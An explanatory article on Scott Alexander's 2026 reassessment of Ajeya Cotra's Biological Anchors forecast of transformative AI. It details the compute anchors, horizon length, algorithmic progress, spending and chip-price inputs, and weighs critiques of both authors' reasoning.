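# Scott Alexander's 2026 review of Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors forecast

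## The 2020 forecast and the 2026 essay about it

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), nicknamed "Bio Anchors", is a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, on when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. TAI is AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation training such a system would take, using the human brain and its evolution as points of comparison, and then estimated when a developer could afford that much. Her central forecast was about 2050.

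On 12 February 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He judged that Cotra had got the hard conceptual parts right but the date wrong by about twenty years. He attributed most of the error to one input, the speed at which researchers find more efficient algorithms.

Alexander has publicly backed an early date for advanced AI, which gives him some interest in finding that the best-known late forecast came from a mistake, though it doesn't make his account wrong. He reviewed the report at length in February 2022, in *Biological Anchors*, where he compared it with a rebuttal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk who expected AI sooner. At that time, Alexander's own trial inputs pushed the median later, to about 2065. By 2025 he expected AI much sooner, and he co-wrote *AI 2027*,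 a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and surpass humans before the end of 2027. His 2026 essay also uses an estimate from the team behind that scenario.

### Why Open Philanthropy wanted a date

Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, wanted the forecast to help it decide how to spend its money. In his 2022 review, Alexander put its funds at $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety. The foundation had begun funding work on AI risk partly because it thought AI could transform the world. In a 2016 piece, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI and, according to Open Philanthropy's summary, argued that there was a better than 10% chance of someone developing it by 2036. He had relied on conversations with technical advisers, and Cotra set out to see whether a worked-out model would support his estimate.

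In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra explained how the result would affect the foundation's spending. If one could tell a plausible story in which the chance of transformative AI within ten to twenty years was in the tens of percent, the foundation would move money towards AI and away from other causes. It could also make more specific bets, because it would have a fair idea of which institutions would build the technology and what kind of model they would use. If she had found no plausible story for the next thirty years, slower investments would have looked better, such as work with high-school students or broad education that takes a generation to show results.

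Alexander's essay is mostly about the median of the forecast, but the early tail mattered more for Open Philanthropy's grants. On the early tail, Cotra answered that the near-term story held up.

Earlier forecasts of this type had a poor record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the processing power of the brain, extended the trend in computer hardware until it reached that level, and predicted human-level AI by 2010. Alexander recounts in his 2022 review that the hardware arrived almost on schedule, but without human-level AI. Cotra told Filan that forecasters in this tradition had estimated the computation needed to run something like a brain but had left out the computation needed to find the right program. In machine learning, that search is training, and it takes far more computation than running the finished program. She also thought that people had split artificially into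 two camps, one expecting AI any day and the other expecting it in some seventy years, when the evidence supported a single broad spread of dates between them.

The report is dated July 2020, a month after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, and Cotra posted it on the web forum LessWrong that September. She called it a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and asked readers not to share the charts on social media. The report grew out of discussions with two of the foundation's technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, though Cotra took sole responsibility for the conclusions.

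### Counting computation

The unit throughout is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, a total called its training compute. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is 10^15 FLOP per second, and a machine running at that speed would need a little over three years to train GPT-3. At the 2020 price given in Alexander's 2022 review, roughly 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the same training would cost about a million dollars.

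Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is three orders of magnitude, or a thousand times, larger than GPT-3's. Alexander puts the whole distance the forecast has to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion.

Effective compute grows when developers buy more chips and also when researchers find better algorithms, which get the same result with less computation. Suppose researchers learn to train a model as good as GPT-3 with half the FLOP. A run of 10^23 FLOP now achieves what would have taken 2 × 10^23 with the algorithms of 2020, so its effective compute, with 2020 as the base year, is 2 × 10^23. The two kinds of gain multiply, so ten times the hardware and ten times the efficiency make a hundredfold increase in effective compute. This has the same effect in Cotra's model as a hundredfold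 increase in hardware alone.

### From computation to a year

The first half of Cotra's model is the training requirement, which is the number of FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew this number, so she gave a probability distribution, which she told Filan spans about 22 orders of magnitude. She built it from six biological reference points, or anchors, which range from the computation in one human upbringing to the computation in all of animal evolution. Most of the report is about this half.

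The second half is a forecast, year by year, of how much effective compute a developer could bring to a single training run. Three things determine it: the dollars that the developer is willing to spend, the FLOP that a dollar buys, and the efficiency of algorithms relative to 2020. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote a detailed summary in the comments under Cotra's LessWrong post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), and his description comes down to one line:

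P(Y) = Pr[ R ≤ S(Y) × F(Y) × A(Y) ]

Here R is the uncertain training requirement, S(Y) is the spending in year Y, F(Y) is the FLOP per dollar, and A(Y) is the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020. The probability that somebody can train a transformative model by year Y is the share of the distribution for R that lies at or below the product on the right.

Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost about $1 billion. She expected FLOP per dollar to double every two and a half years, rising from 10^17 in 2020 to 4 × 10^17 in 2025, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the necessary compute every two to three years. That adds roughly another factor of four, for an effective compute of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, or about 16,000 times what GPT-3 used. The anchors she favoured have medians of about 10^31 FLOP or more, so very little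 of the distribution lay within reach in 2025, and the model gave transformative AI by then a correspondingly low probability. The model repeats this calculation for each later year, with more effective compute each time.

In the actual spreadsheet, Cotra let the pace of algorithmic progress differ between anchors, so no single curve of effective compute applies to all of them, and she made each trend level off eventually. She also gave the six anchors only 90% of her probability. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the other 10% covers the possibility that all six fall well short of the real requirement. The model's probability can therefore never rise above 90%.

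The model uses a distribution for the compute requirement but a single best guess for each year's spending, prices and algorithms, a difference that matters a good deal for what went wrong later. Nearly all of the spread in the model's dates comes from doubt about how much compute AI needs, and hardly any from doubt about how fast effective compute would grow.

Biological Anchors estimates the year in which the final training run becomes affordable. Cotra used that year as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, and she acknowledged that the two could differ. Transformative AI would arrive later if developers lacked the data or training environments, or had trouble with reliability. It would arrive earlier if several cheaper, specialised systems could together do what she asked of one general model.

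### The probabilities, and three versions of the median

With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the model gives a probability of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. Alexander's 2022 review gives two other points on the same curve, 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. For 2036, the year in Karnofsky's original claim, the forecast was roughly 15%, according to Cotra's recap in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022).

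Later writers give the forecast's median as 2050, 2052 or 2053. The model's output is 2052, the figure that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats. Cotra then weighed the reasons for expecting transformative AI before or after the compute became affordable, guessed that they roughly cancelled, and rounded her overall median to 2050. Her recap and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) use that number. Alexander's essay gives 2053 as the starting point for a 2023 revision of the model by Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher. Alexander does not explain the extra year, and his argument does not depend on it.

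The range Cotra put around the median is more informative than the choice among these three. According to Shah's summary, she varied her inputs and concluded that the earliest median one could plausibly defend was 2040 and the latest was 2080. Two years later she moved her own median to 2040, the early end of that range.

### Transformative AI and AGI

Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on the world. Open Philanthropy had described it as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, and she quantified this as economic growth ten times faster than today's. Annual growth would rise from roughly 3% to more than 30%, so the economy would double about every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. The definition doesn't specify how the software works internally or whether it is one program or many.

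To estimate a training requirement, Cotra had to specify what would be trained. She pictured a "virtual human", a single model that could do a remote worker's job about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person, with copies at work throughout the economy. She thought this was somewhat more than a transformation would require, because a transformative model could lack some human skills if it was strong enough in other areas.

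Alexander's essay mostly uses the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) without defining it. The term usually means AI about as capable as people across intellectual work, whatever its effect on the economy. AGI and transformative AI would arrive at nearly the same time if capable systems set off explosive growth almost at once, but AGI could come years earlier if laws, physical bottlenecks or slow adoption held growth back.

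Some forecasters see a wide gap between AGI and transformative AI. In a survey at the end of a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070 and transformative AI only 3.75%. The survey reduced the bar for transformative AI to 15% economic growth in a year, about half of what Cotra had in mind. Hadshar warns against relying too heavily on these answers, since the same group gave such growth a 3% chance by 2100, lower than its figure for 2070. Still, a forecast of AGI in 2030 and a forecast of transformative AI in 2050 are not strictly twenty years apart, because they predict different events. Alexander does not address this in his comparison.

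### What the essay concludes

Alexander thinks Cotra's model was sound but one input, the growth rate of effective compute, was badly wrong. She expected progress to come from scale, and developers have since built the giant data centres that her spending forecast implied. She treated better algorithms as a multiplier on compute, and he thinks that still describes what researchers have achieved, with no new paradigm needed so far. He also thinks even the stranger anchors did little to distort the forecast, because those that were too high offset those that were too low. Cotra's and Davidson's inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. In a 2025 review of Davidson's model, John Crox used data from the research group Epoch AI to put the figure at 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra said she had studied least. The forecasters had assumed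 30% a year, and Alexander puts it at 200%. He concludes that a forecaster can get almost everything right and still miss by decades because of one parameter. When Crox put the Epoch figures into Davidson's version of the model, the resulting date for AGI was 2030.

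## How much computation the biological anchors say is needed

For the anchors she trusted most, Cotra worked out the training requirement with one formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation a model performs in one "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in a second. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one training example. P is the number of parameters, the values in the model that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of training examples a model with P parameters needs.

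### From a brain to a training run

The estimate of F starts with a 2020 Open Philanthropy report by Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's task performance, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. First, he estimated the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Second, he scaled up from parts of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina. The other two methods used the limit that the brain's energy supply puts on its computing and the rate at which its neurons communicate. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, and that a requirement above 10^21 was unlikely.

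A rough count of synapses, the connections between neurons, gives a similar estimate. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. At one FLOP per signal, that is 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second. People disagree about how many FLOP each signal should count as, which is one reason estimates of this kind range so widely.

Carlsmith's figure is for running a system as capable as a brain, which takes far less computation than training one. But as he noted in a shorter post for Open Philanthropy, the hardware needed for training depends on the hardware needed to run the finished system. Cotra's forecast builds on his work to estimate the computation needed for training.

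Cotra assumed that 2020 network designs were less efficient than the brain. Her central guess was that a transformative model would need 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the figure for the brain.

Cotra then estimated the model's size from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input. She thought 0.1 to 10 such passes a second would be enough, partly because people read about four words a second and fighter pilots react in about a tenth of a second. A model running at 10^16 FLOP per second would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centred her distribution on 3 × 10^14, which is close to the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.

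Larger networks need more training examples, and Cotra concluded from theory and experiment that the number of examples grows slightly more slowly than the number of parameters. In an illustration elsewhere in the report, she used the formula examples = 1,700 × parameters^0.8, under which a network with twice the parameters needs about 1.7 times the examples.

With these central values, the anchor she thought most likely, in which an example lasts about 8.8 hours, works out as follows:

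- Examples: 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14, or about two per parameter
- Length of each example: 8.8 hours ≈ 3.2 × 10^4 subjective seconds
- Computation per subjective second: 10^16 FLOP
- Product: about 2 × 10^35 FLOP

The experience in that training run totals about 650 billion subjective years. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read.

Cotra's median for this anchor is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about a seventh of the product above. She drew each input from a probability distribution rather than multiplying the middle values. The two methods can give different answers when distributions are lopsided, or when inputs rise and fall together, as model size and computation do here. The values of K and α in her illustration may also differ from the middle of her distributions. The gap is small for this forecast, because effective compute would grow sevenfold in about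 a year and a half at the 3.6-fold annual growth that Cotra's inputs implied.

At 2020 prices, 3 × 10^34 FLOP would have cost about $3 × 10^17, several thousand times the world's annual output.

### Why horizon length was the largest uncertainty

Cotra was less sure of the horizon length, H, than of any other input. She considered anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. H multiplies everything else, so a horizon ten times longer requires ten times as much computation.

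Horizon length is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. It is very short for a language model that predicts the next word, because each prediction can be checked almost at once. If a model spends a subjective year on a proof and the trainers grade only the finished proof, the model has to run for that whole subjective year to produce a single training example.

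Cotra argued for long horizons because she thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person, and the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, is far less efficient than that. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of the video game StarCraft, whereas professional players train for a few years. Cotra doubted that researchers could write a learning algorithm as good as the human one by hand. She thought they would more likely have to use the inefficient method to train a model that learns efficiently, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have done something similar with animals, over generations that lasted months or years. She therefore assumed by default that it might take months or years of experience to tell which of two models learned better.

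One possible objection in 2020 was that meta-learning had barely worked. Cotra replied that nobody had yet paid for a fair test. Suppose the goal is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, with a horizon of an hour and a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's. Her formula puts the training at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $200 million at the time, for something with little commercial value. (Her printed working has the wrong number in the place of the parameter count, but the total is right for the 3 × 10^9 parameters she had in mind.)

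She also gave reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. People can reward a step that looks sensible without waiting to see how it turns out. Developers can train a model on short pieces of reasoning and string them together. Some skills learned on short problems carry over to long ones, and the part that needs long experience may be simple. OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2 trained with a horizon of about two minutes and beat strong human players in games that last about twenty minutes. Its excellent close combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

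Real training would mix short and long examples, and the average depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's toy models, a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what remains goes to skills ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is about 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. She had no good evidence for either figure, and she found that differing hunches on this question explained much of the disagreement about dates among the people she consulted.

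She dealt with this by splitting the range into three anchors, each covering a factor of a thousand. Short horizons run from one second to about 17 minutes, medium ones from there to 1.7 weeks, and long ones from there to 32 years. The middle values are 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year.

### The other three anchors, and the weights

The lifetime anchor requires the least computation. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP in total. Cotra raised this a thousandfold because machine learning already used far more experience than a person gets (GPT-3's training data amounted to about 100 lifetimes' worth), and because babies may start with knowledge supplied by evolution. She also took some guidance from a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, who found that human artefacts tend to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to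 manufacture than their natural counterparts.

That gave a median of 10^27 FLOP, which Cotra then raised to 10^28. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, and she argued that if that much computation could produce transformative AI, some company would already have done it. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below AlphaStar's to zero and reduced the probabilities between 10^23 and 10^27, by less towards the top of that range. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and almost nothing from the others.

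The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing speed but takes the parameter count from the human genome, which holds about 750 million bytes. The idea is that evolution acted on compact genomes that build large brains, and researchers might find a similar shortcut. Each training example still spans years, because evolution selected genomes over whole lives. Cotra was sceptical because, if the shortcut were available, a model that learned video games like a person should have cost only two or three million dollars to train, and nobody had built one.

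For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, a period she took to be about 10^16 seconds. She used a nematode as the average ancestor, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second, and assumed that 10^21 such animals were alive at any moment. That gives 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period. She said she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other, and that engineers could probably improve on natural selection by using smaller populations and cleaner tests of ability.

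Cotra set the weights starting with the anchor that has the highest computation estimate, evolution. Of the 90% that the anchors share, she gave 10% to evolution, because she thought there was an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's amount of computation or less would be enough. She gave the three anchors with the lowest estimates 35% between them.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
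|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-scale network, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-scale network, examples of 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
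| Long-horizon network | Brain-scale network, examples of 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the anchors | none given | 10% |

The table follows Cotra's own text, but some of its figures differ in other accounts. Epoch AI gives the short-horizon anchor a weight of 15% and a median of about 10^32, and the long-horizon anchor a weight of 20% and a median of about 10^37.

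### Whether the extreme anchors cancel

Alexander's summary in the Astral Codex Ten essay differs from Cotra's report in several details. He counts five anchors, but she has six. He puts the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times her figure. He also says she was right to ignore every animal except nematodes as a rounding error. But by her numbers, the people alive today together perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, nearly as much as all the nematodes. She left humans out because there have been so many of them for only a tiny part of the 600 million years the anchor covers.

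Cotra mixed whole distributions, with a 5% chance that the true requirement comes from the lifetime distribution, a 20% chance that it comes from the short-horizon one, and so on, though Alexander calls the result a weighted average of the anchors. An ordinary average of the medians would be useless, because evolution's 10^41 would far outweigh everything else. Averaging the exponents with the weights in the table works much better, giving about 3.5 × 10^34 FLOP, almost exactly the median of the medium-horizon anchor. Using 10^45 for evolution raises this to about 10^35, so that slip has little effect on Alexander's argument.

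More importantly, Alexander claims that the extremes cancel, so a forecaster could keep only the medium-horizon anchor and get nearly the same date. The weights support this for the median date. The anchors that require less computation than the medium-horizon one have a combined probability of 35%, as do the two that require more together with the 10% for "none of these". The median of the whole distribution must therefore fall near the middle of the medium-horizon anchor's distribution.

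Alexander is unsure whether this was the method working as intended or good luck. Cotra chose the weights that produced the balance, with 35% on each side, by judgement rather than deriving them from biology. The medium-horizon anchor is in the middle because she thought it the most likely and had about equal doubts in both directions.

On Cotra's assumptions, effective compute would have reached between 10^29 and 10^30 FLOP by 2030. That is above the median of the lifetime anchor and within two orders of magnitude of the short-horizon median, but more than four orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon median. Much of the 8% chance that she gave to transformative AI by 2030 must therefore have come from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. Without them, the forecast's median would have been the same, but the probability of an early arrival, on which Open Philanthropy's grants most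 depended, would probably have fallen. Alexander complains that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as some people now expect, but that chance would have been even lower without the anchors he treats as dispensable.

He adds that the choice among horizon lengths hardly matters when the total distance is twelve orders of magnitude. This is hard to accept, because the short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, more than half of that distance. Growing by that much takes nearly thirteen years at the rate Cotra's inputs implied, and a little under seven at Crox's corrected rate. Because a mistake about the anchors shifts the forecast by fewer years when growth is faster, the claim is closer to true now than it was in 2020, but seven years is still a long time in a forecast whose corrected date is 2030.

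### Schneider-Joseph's objection to the starting point

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the essay, raised a different problem, which Alexander shared in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had to judge how much less efficient the algorithms of 2020 were than the brain. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that her reference points included dialysis machines and kidneys, solar panels and leaves, and the energy efficiency of a V100, a graphics chip common in AI work at the time. Most of these have nothing to do with machine learning, so a forecaster who made the same comparisons in 2000 or 2040 would have reached much the same answer about the algorithms of that year.

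The training requirement is meant to describe the algorithms of 2020 in particular. A forecaster using the kidney comparison in 2000 could have set the same requirement for that year's algorithms. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, as Cotra roughly assumed, that forecaster would have expected it to be about 250 times lower by 2020. The two forecasts cannot both be right, and comparing a dialysis machine with a kidney gives no reason to prefer either. With the threefold annual progress that Alexander takes from Epoch AI, a baseline that is wrong by only five years produces the same error. Alexander's correction to the forecast therefore strengthens this objection, because the starting year matters more when algorithms improve faster.

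Alexander found the point interesting enough to ask whether everyone had missed it. In Cotra's defence, the comparison with the V100 would have come out differently in 2000, when chips were far less efficient, although that difference comes from hardware and is weak evidence about algorithms. The objection also applies to only part of the formula. Cotra took the number of examples a network needs, and the ratio of its computation to its parameters, from real networks of around 2020, so those figures are specific to that time.

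The adjustment is also smaller than the objection suggests. Schneider-Joseph quotes an estimate that algorithms were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. In calculating the requirement, Cotra set the model's computation only one order of magnitude above the brain's. She estimated that each tenfold increase in model computation multiplies training computation by about a hundred, because a larger model also needs more examples. Using 2.5 orders instead of one would therefore have raised the requirement by nearly three orders of magnitude, or about five years of growth at the rate her inputs implied.

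Comparing models with animals provides a better check on the year than the kidney comparison, because it at least involves the algorithms of 2020. If the framework is right, the machine-learning models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and far less capable than mice, which have much larger brains. Cotra thought this did not obviously conflict with what people saw. But it is hard to say whether a program that writes passable English but cannot find a flower is smarter than a bee, so the comparison would reveal an error of ten orders of magnitude but could easily miss one of two or three.

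### Horizon length and the METR time horizon

Alexander uses the progress of recent models to narrow down the anchors. His evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and publishes a measure called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve passes through 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model itself finishes.

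METR reported in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI models could complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When Alexander wrote in February 2026, the best models could do tasks of around six hours at that reliability, and the doubling time had shortened to about five months. By the end of 2026, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

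In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander rules out the "seconds" anchor because AGI has not arrived, even though models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and have made substantial progress on tasks that take hours. He also thinks the "years" anchor is unlikely, because people can split most projects into parts that take less than a year.

The first inference does not hold, because the two horizons measure different things. Cotra's is how long a model must run during training before its trainers can tell whether it did well, while METR's is how long a task the finished model can complete. OpenAI's Dota program had a training horizon of two minutes but played games that lasted twenty. The gap is much larger for language models, which learn most of what they know by predicting the next word, with a horizon of about a second. The best of them now complete work that takes people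 hours. If training on short examples produces models that can do long tasks, the short-horizon anchor looks more plausible, since this kind of carry-over was one of Cotra's main reasons for taking it seriously.

Developers now also train models by giving them whole problems and rewarding them for the final answer, which lengthens the training horizon. METR's results cannot show how much of the improvement comes from these longer examples and how much from next-word prediction, so they do not confirm the short-horizon anchor either.

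A proper test of the short-horizon anchor would compare the computation it requires with the computation available. Its median requirement is 10^31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If effective compute started at GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and grew 10.7-fold a year, it reached about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2026, still about 70 times too little. The absence of transformative AI so far therefore counts against the lower part of the short-horizon distribution but not the upper half. It counts more heavily against the lifetime anchor, because effective compute has already passed that anchor's median of 10^28 FLOP. Cotra made the same kind of update in 2020, when she gave less probability to every requirement that companies could already afford.

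The AI Futures team, which produced *AI 2027*, guessed that AI would begin serious self-improvement at a time horizon of between a few weeks and a few months. If so, Alexander says, all three of Cotra's horizon anchors were wrong by at least an order of magnitude. But her anchors are adjoining ranges that together cover everything from one second to 32 years. Three weeks of full-time work is about 430,000 seconds, which is inside the medium range, and three months of full-time work is just inside the long one. Even the middle of the long range, one year, is only four times a horizon of three calendar months. Alexander warns that the team's figure may not translate directly to METR's graph. It translates even less directly to the length of a training example.

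Alexander discards both the short-horizon anchor, which had 20% of the weight, and the long-horizon anchor, which had 15%. The median date changes little because the two removals largely offset each other. Discarding only the short-horizon anchor, the one he considers ruled out, would have made the forecast later.

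## Spending, chip prices and training time: the forecast of physical compute

The other half of Cotra's model, the forecast of what a developer could afford, starts with physical compute, the number of operations the chips perform during a training run, before any allowance for better algorithms:

Physical compute = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar

Hadshar has collected the passages in which Cotra explained her starting values for both factors and how she expected them to grow.

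### What developers would spend

Cotra's reference point in 2020 was AlphaStar, whose training cost about $1 million. She guessed that companies had already completed unpublished runs two to eight times larger. She expected a $1 billion run by 2025, a thousand times AlphaStar's cost, which would require spending to double about every six months for five years.

Cotra thought this plausible because spending had recently been rising at about that pace, and companies such as Google could afford it. She also thought there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to pay a few hundred million dollars for a training run that yielded little more than promising research. Her conservative forecast for 2025 was $300 million.

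After 2025 she expected slower growth. She worked backwards from what a company could raise by 2040 if it believed it could train a transformative model. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash. Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion, and she thought one could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a single venture, enough for a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars. But salaries, data and smaller experiments would take much of the money, and she estimated that a whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the computation for its final training run. She settled on $100 billion for the final run in 2040.

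To rise from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years, spending must double about every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two years in her text and used two and a half in her spreadsheet. Spending that had been growing fourfold a year until 2025 would afterwards grow only about 1.4-fold a year at the first rate, or 1.3-fold at the second.

Cotra capped spending on a single training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she expected to grow by 3% a year. Her precedents were the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1% of American GDP in 2021 at $233 billion. If spending doubled every two and a half years from 2025, it would reach the cap in the late 2040s, shortly before the forecast's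 median date.

### What a dollar would buy

Cotra based her 2020 price of computation on the cost of renting a V100 chip, about $1 an hour. She assumed that developers got about a third of the chip's theoretical speed. Her figure of 10^17 FLOP per dollar amounts to about 28 trillion useful operations per second from each rented chip.

To estimate how fast the price of compute would fall, Cotra weighed two trends. From 2008 to 2018, FLOP per dollar had doubled about every three and a half years. The older trend was faster and had lasted much longer, through more than one change in the underlying hardware. Cotra gave the recent trend more weight, but did not think it made sense to extend ten slow years over several decades. A technical adviser also told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip was a large improvement on the V100. She settled on FLOP per dollar doubling every two and a half years.

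Cotra expected part of that growth to come from chips designed specifically for deep learning, which would bring a one-time sixfold gain within five to ten years. Moving data accounted for most of a chip's cost, and keeping memory closer to the arithmetic could cut total costs by a factor of three. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones could halve them again.

The ceiling was 10^24 FLOP per dollar, ten million times the 2020 value. If FLOP per dollar doubled every two and a half years, chips would take more than fifty years after 2025 to reach it. Cotra had no specific technology in mind for most of this improvement, but she mentioned optical computing, three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing, quantum computing and improvements to silicon that nobody had yet thought of. She considered the price forecast reasonably solid until about 2040 and much less so after. Because she had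 not interviewed any hardware experts, she called the forecast the estimate "most likely to be knowably mistaken".

Cotra was right about that, and by 2022 she had found three errors in her starting price. The A100 gave two to three times as much computation per dollar as the V100. Large companies paid between a third and a half of the public rental price. Developers had also learned to use about half of a chip's speed instead of a third. Together these changes multiply FLOP per dollar by 6 to 14, and her forecast for 2025 rose from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18.

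### Why the length of a run matters

The Astral Codex Ten essay adds a third factor, the length of the training run, and says that Cotra and Davidson ignored it. Whether the formula needs this factor depends on what counts as spending. Cotra priced computation by the hour, so in her model a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much, and spending already accounts for length. Alexander defines spending as money for chips and data centres. A company that owns its chips can get twice the computation from the same purchase by running them for six months instead of three, so his version needs a separate factor for length.

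Using the wrong version counts the same growth twice. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives growth of 3.5-fold a year in training costs and 1.49-fold a year in chip performance per dollar. The product is 5.2, which already accounts for the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch reports in training compute. Multiplying by the growth in run length as well would give more than 7. (The match is approximate, because the figure for chips covers only the years since 2023.)

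Even with hourly pricing, leaving out run length hid how much of the growth in training compute came from longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Over five years, that alone gives more than five times as much computation from the same number of chips. Epoch attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

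Developers can't lengthen training runs indefinitely. A long run commits a developer to the chips and algorithms it started with, while a competitor who starts later can use better ones. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027, though it could be as early as 2025 or as late as 2029. After that, developers would have to buy chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate. In Epoch AI's discussion of AI in 2040, one speaker expected growth to fall below fivefold a year partly for this reason. Cotra's model treats a dollar spent on a longer run and a dollar spent on a larger cluster as the same, so it does not predict such a change.

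### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra had forecast 4 × 10^26 for 2025, which was only about 20% too low after five years in which training compute grew more than a thousandfold.

Cotra's forecast of physical compute was probably close because she overestimated both spending and the price of compute, and the two errors offset each other. At the 2025 price she forecast in 2020, training Grok 4 would have cost $1.25 billion. At her corrected price, it would have cost about $130 million. If she had combined the corrected price with her original spending forecast of $1 billion, she would have forecast 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly eight times too much.

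It is harder to say whether a developer had spent $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the largest final runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. If so, Cotra's forecast was up to two years early. But *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that leading developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024.

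The two figures may not cover the same costs. Epoch counts energy and the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up. If a chip costs $30,000 and the run takes a tenth of its working life, Epoch counts $3,000. An executive might reasonably include more. Epoch's method is closer to Cotra's hourly rental price, so her dollar forecast was probably somewhat high.

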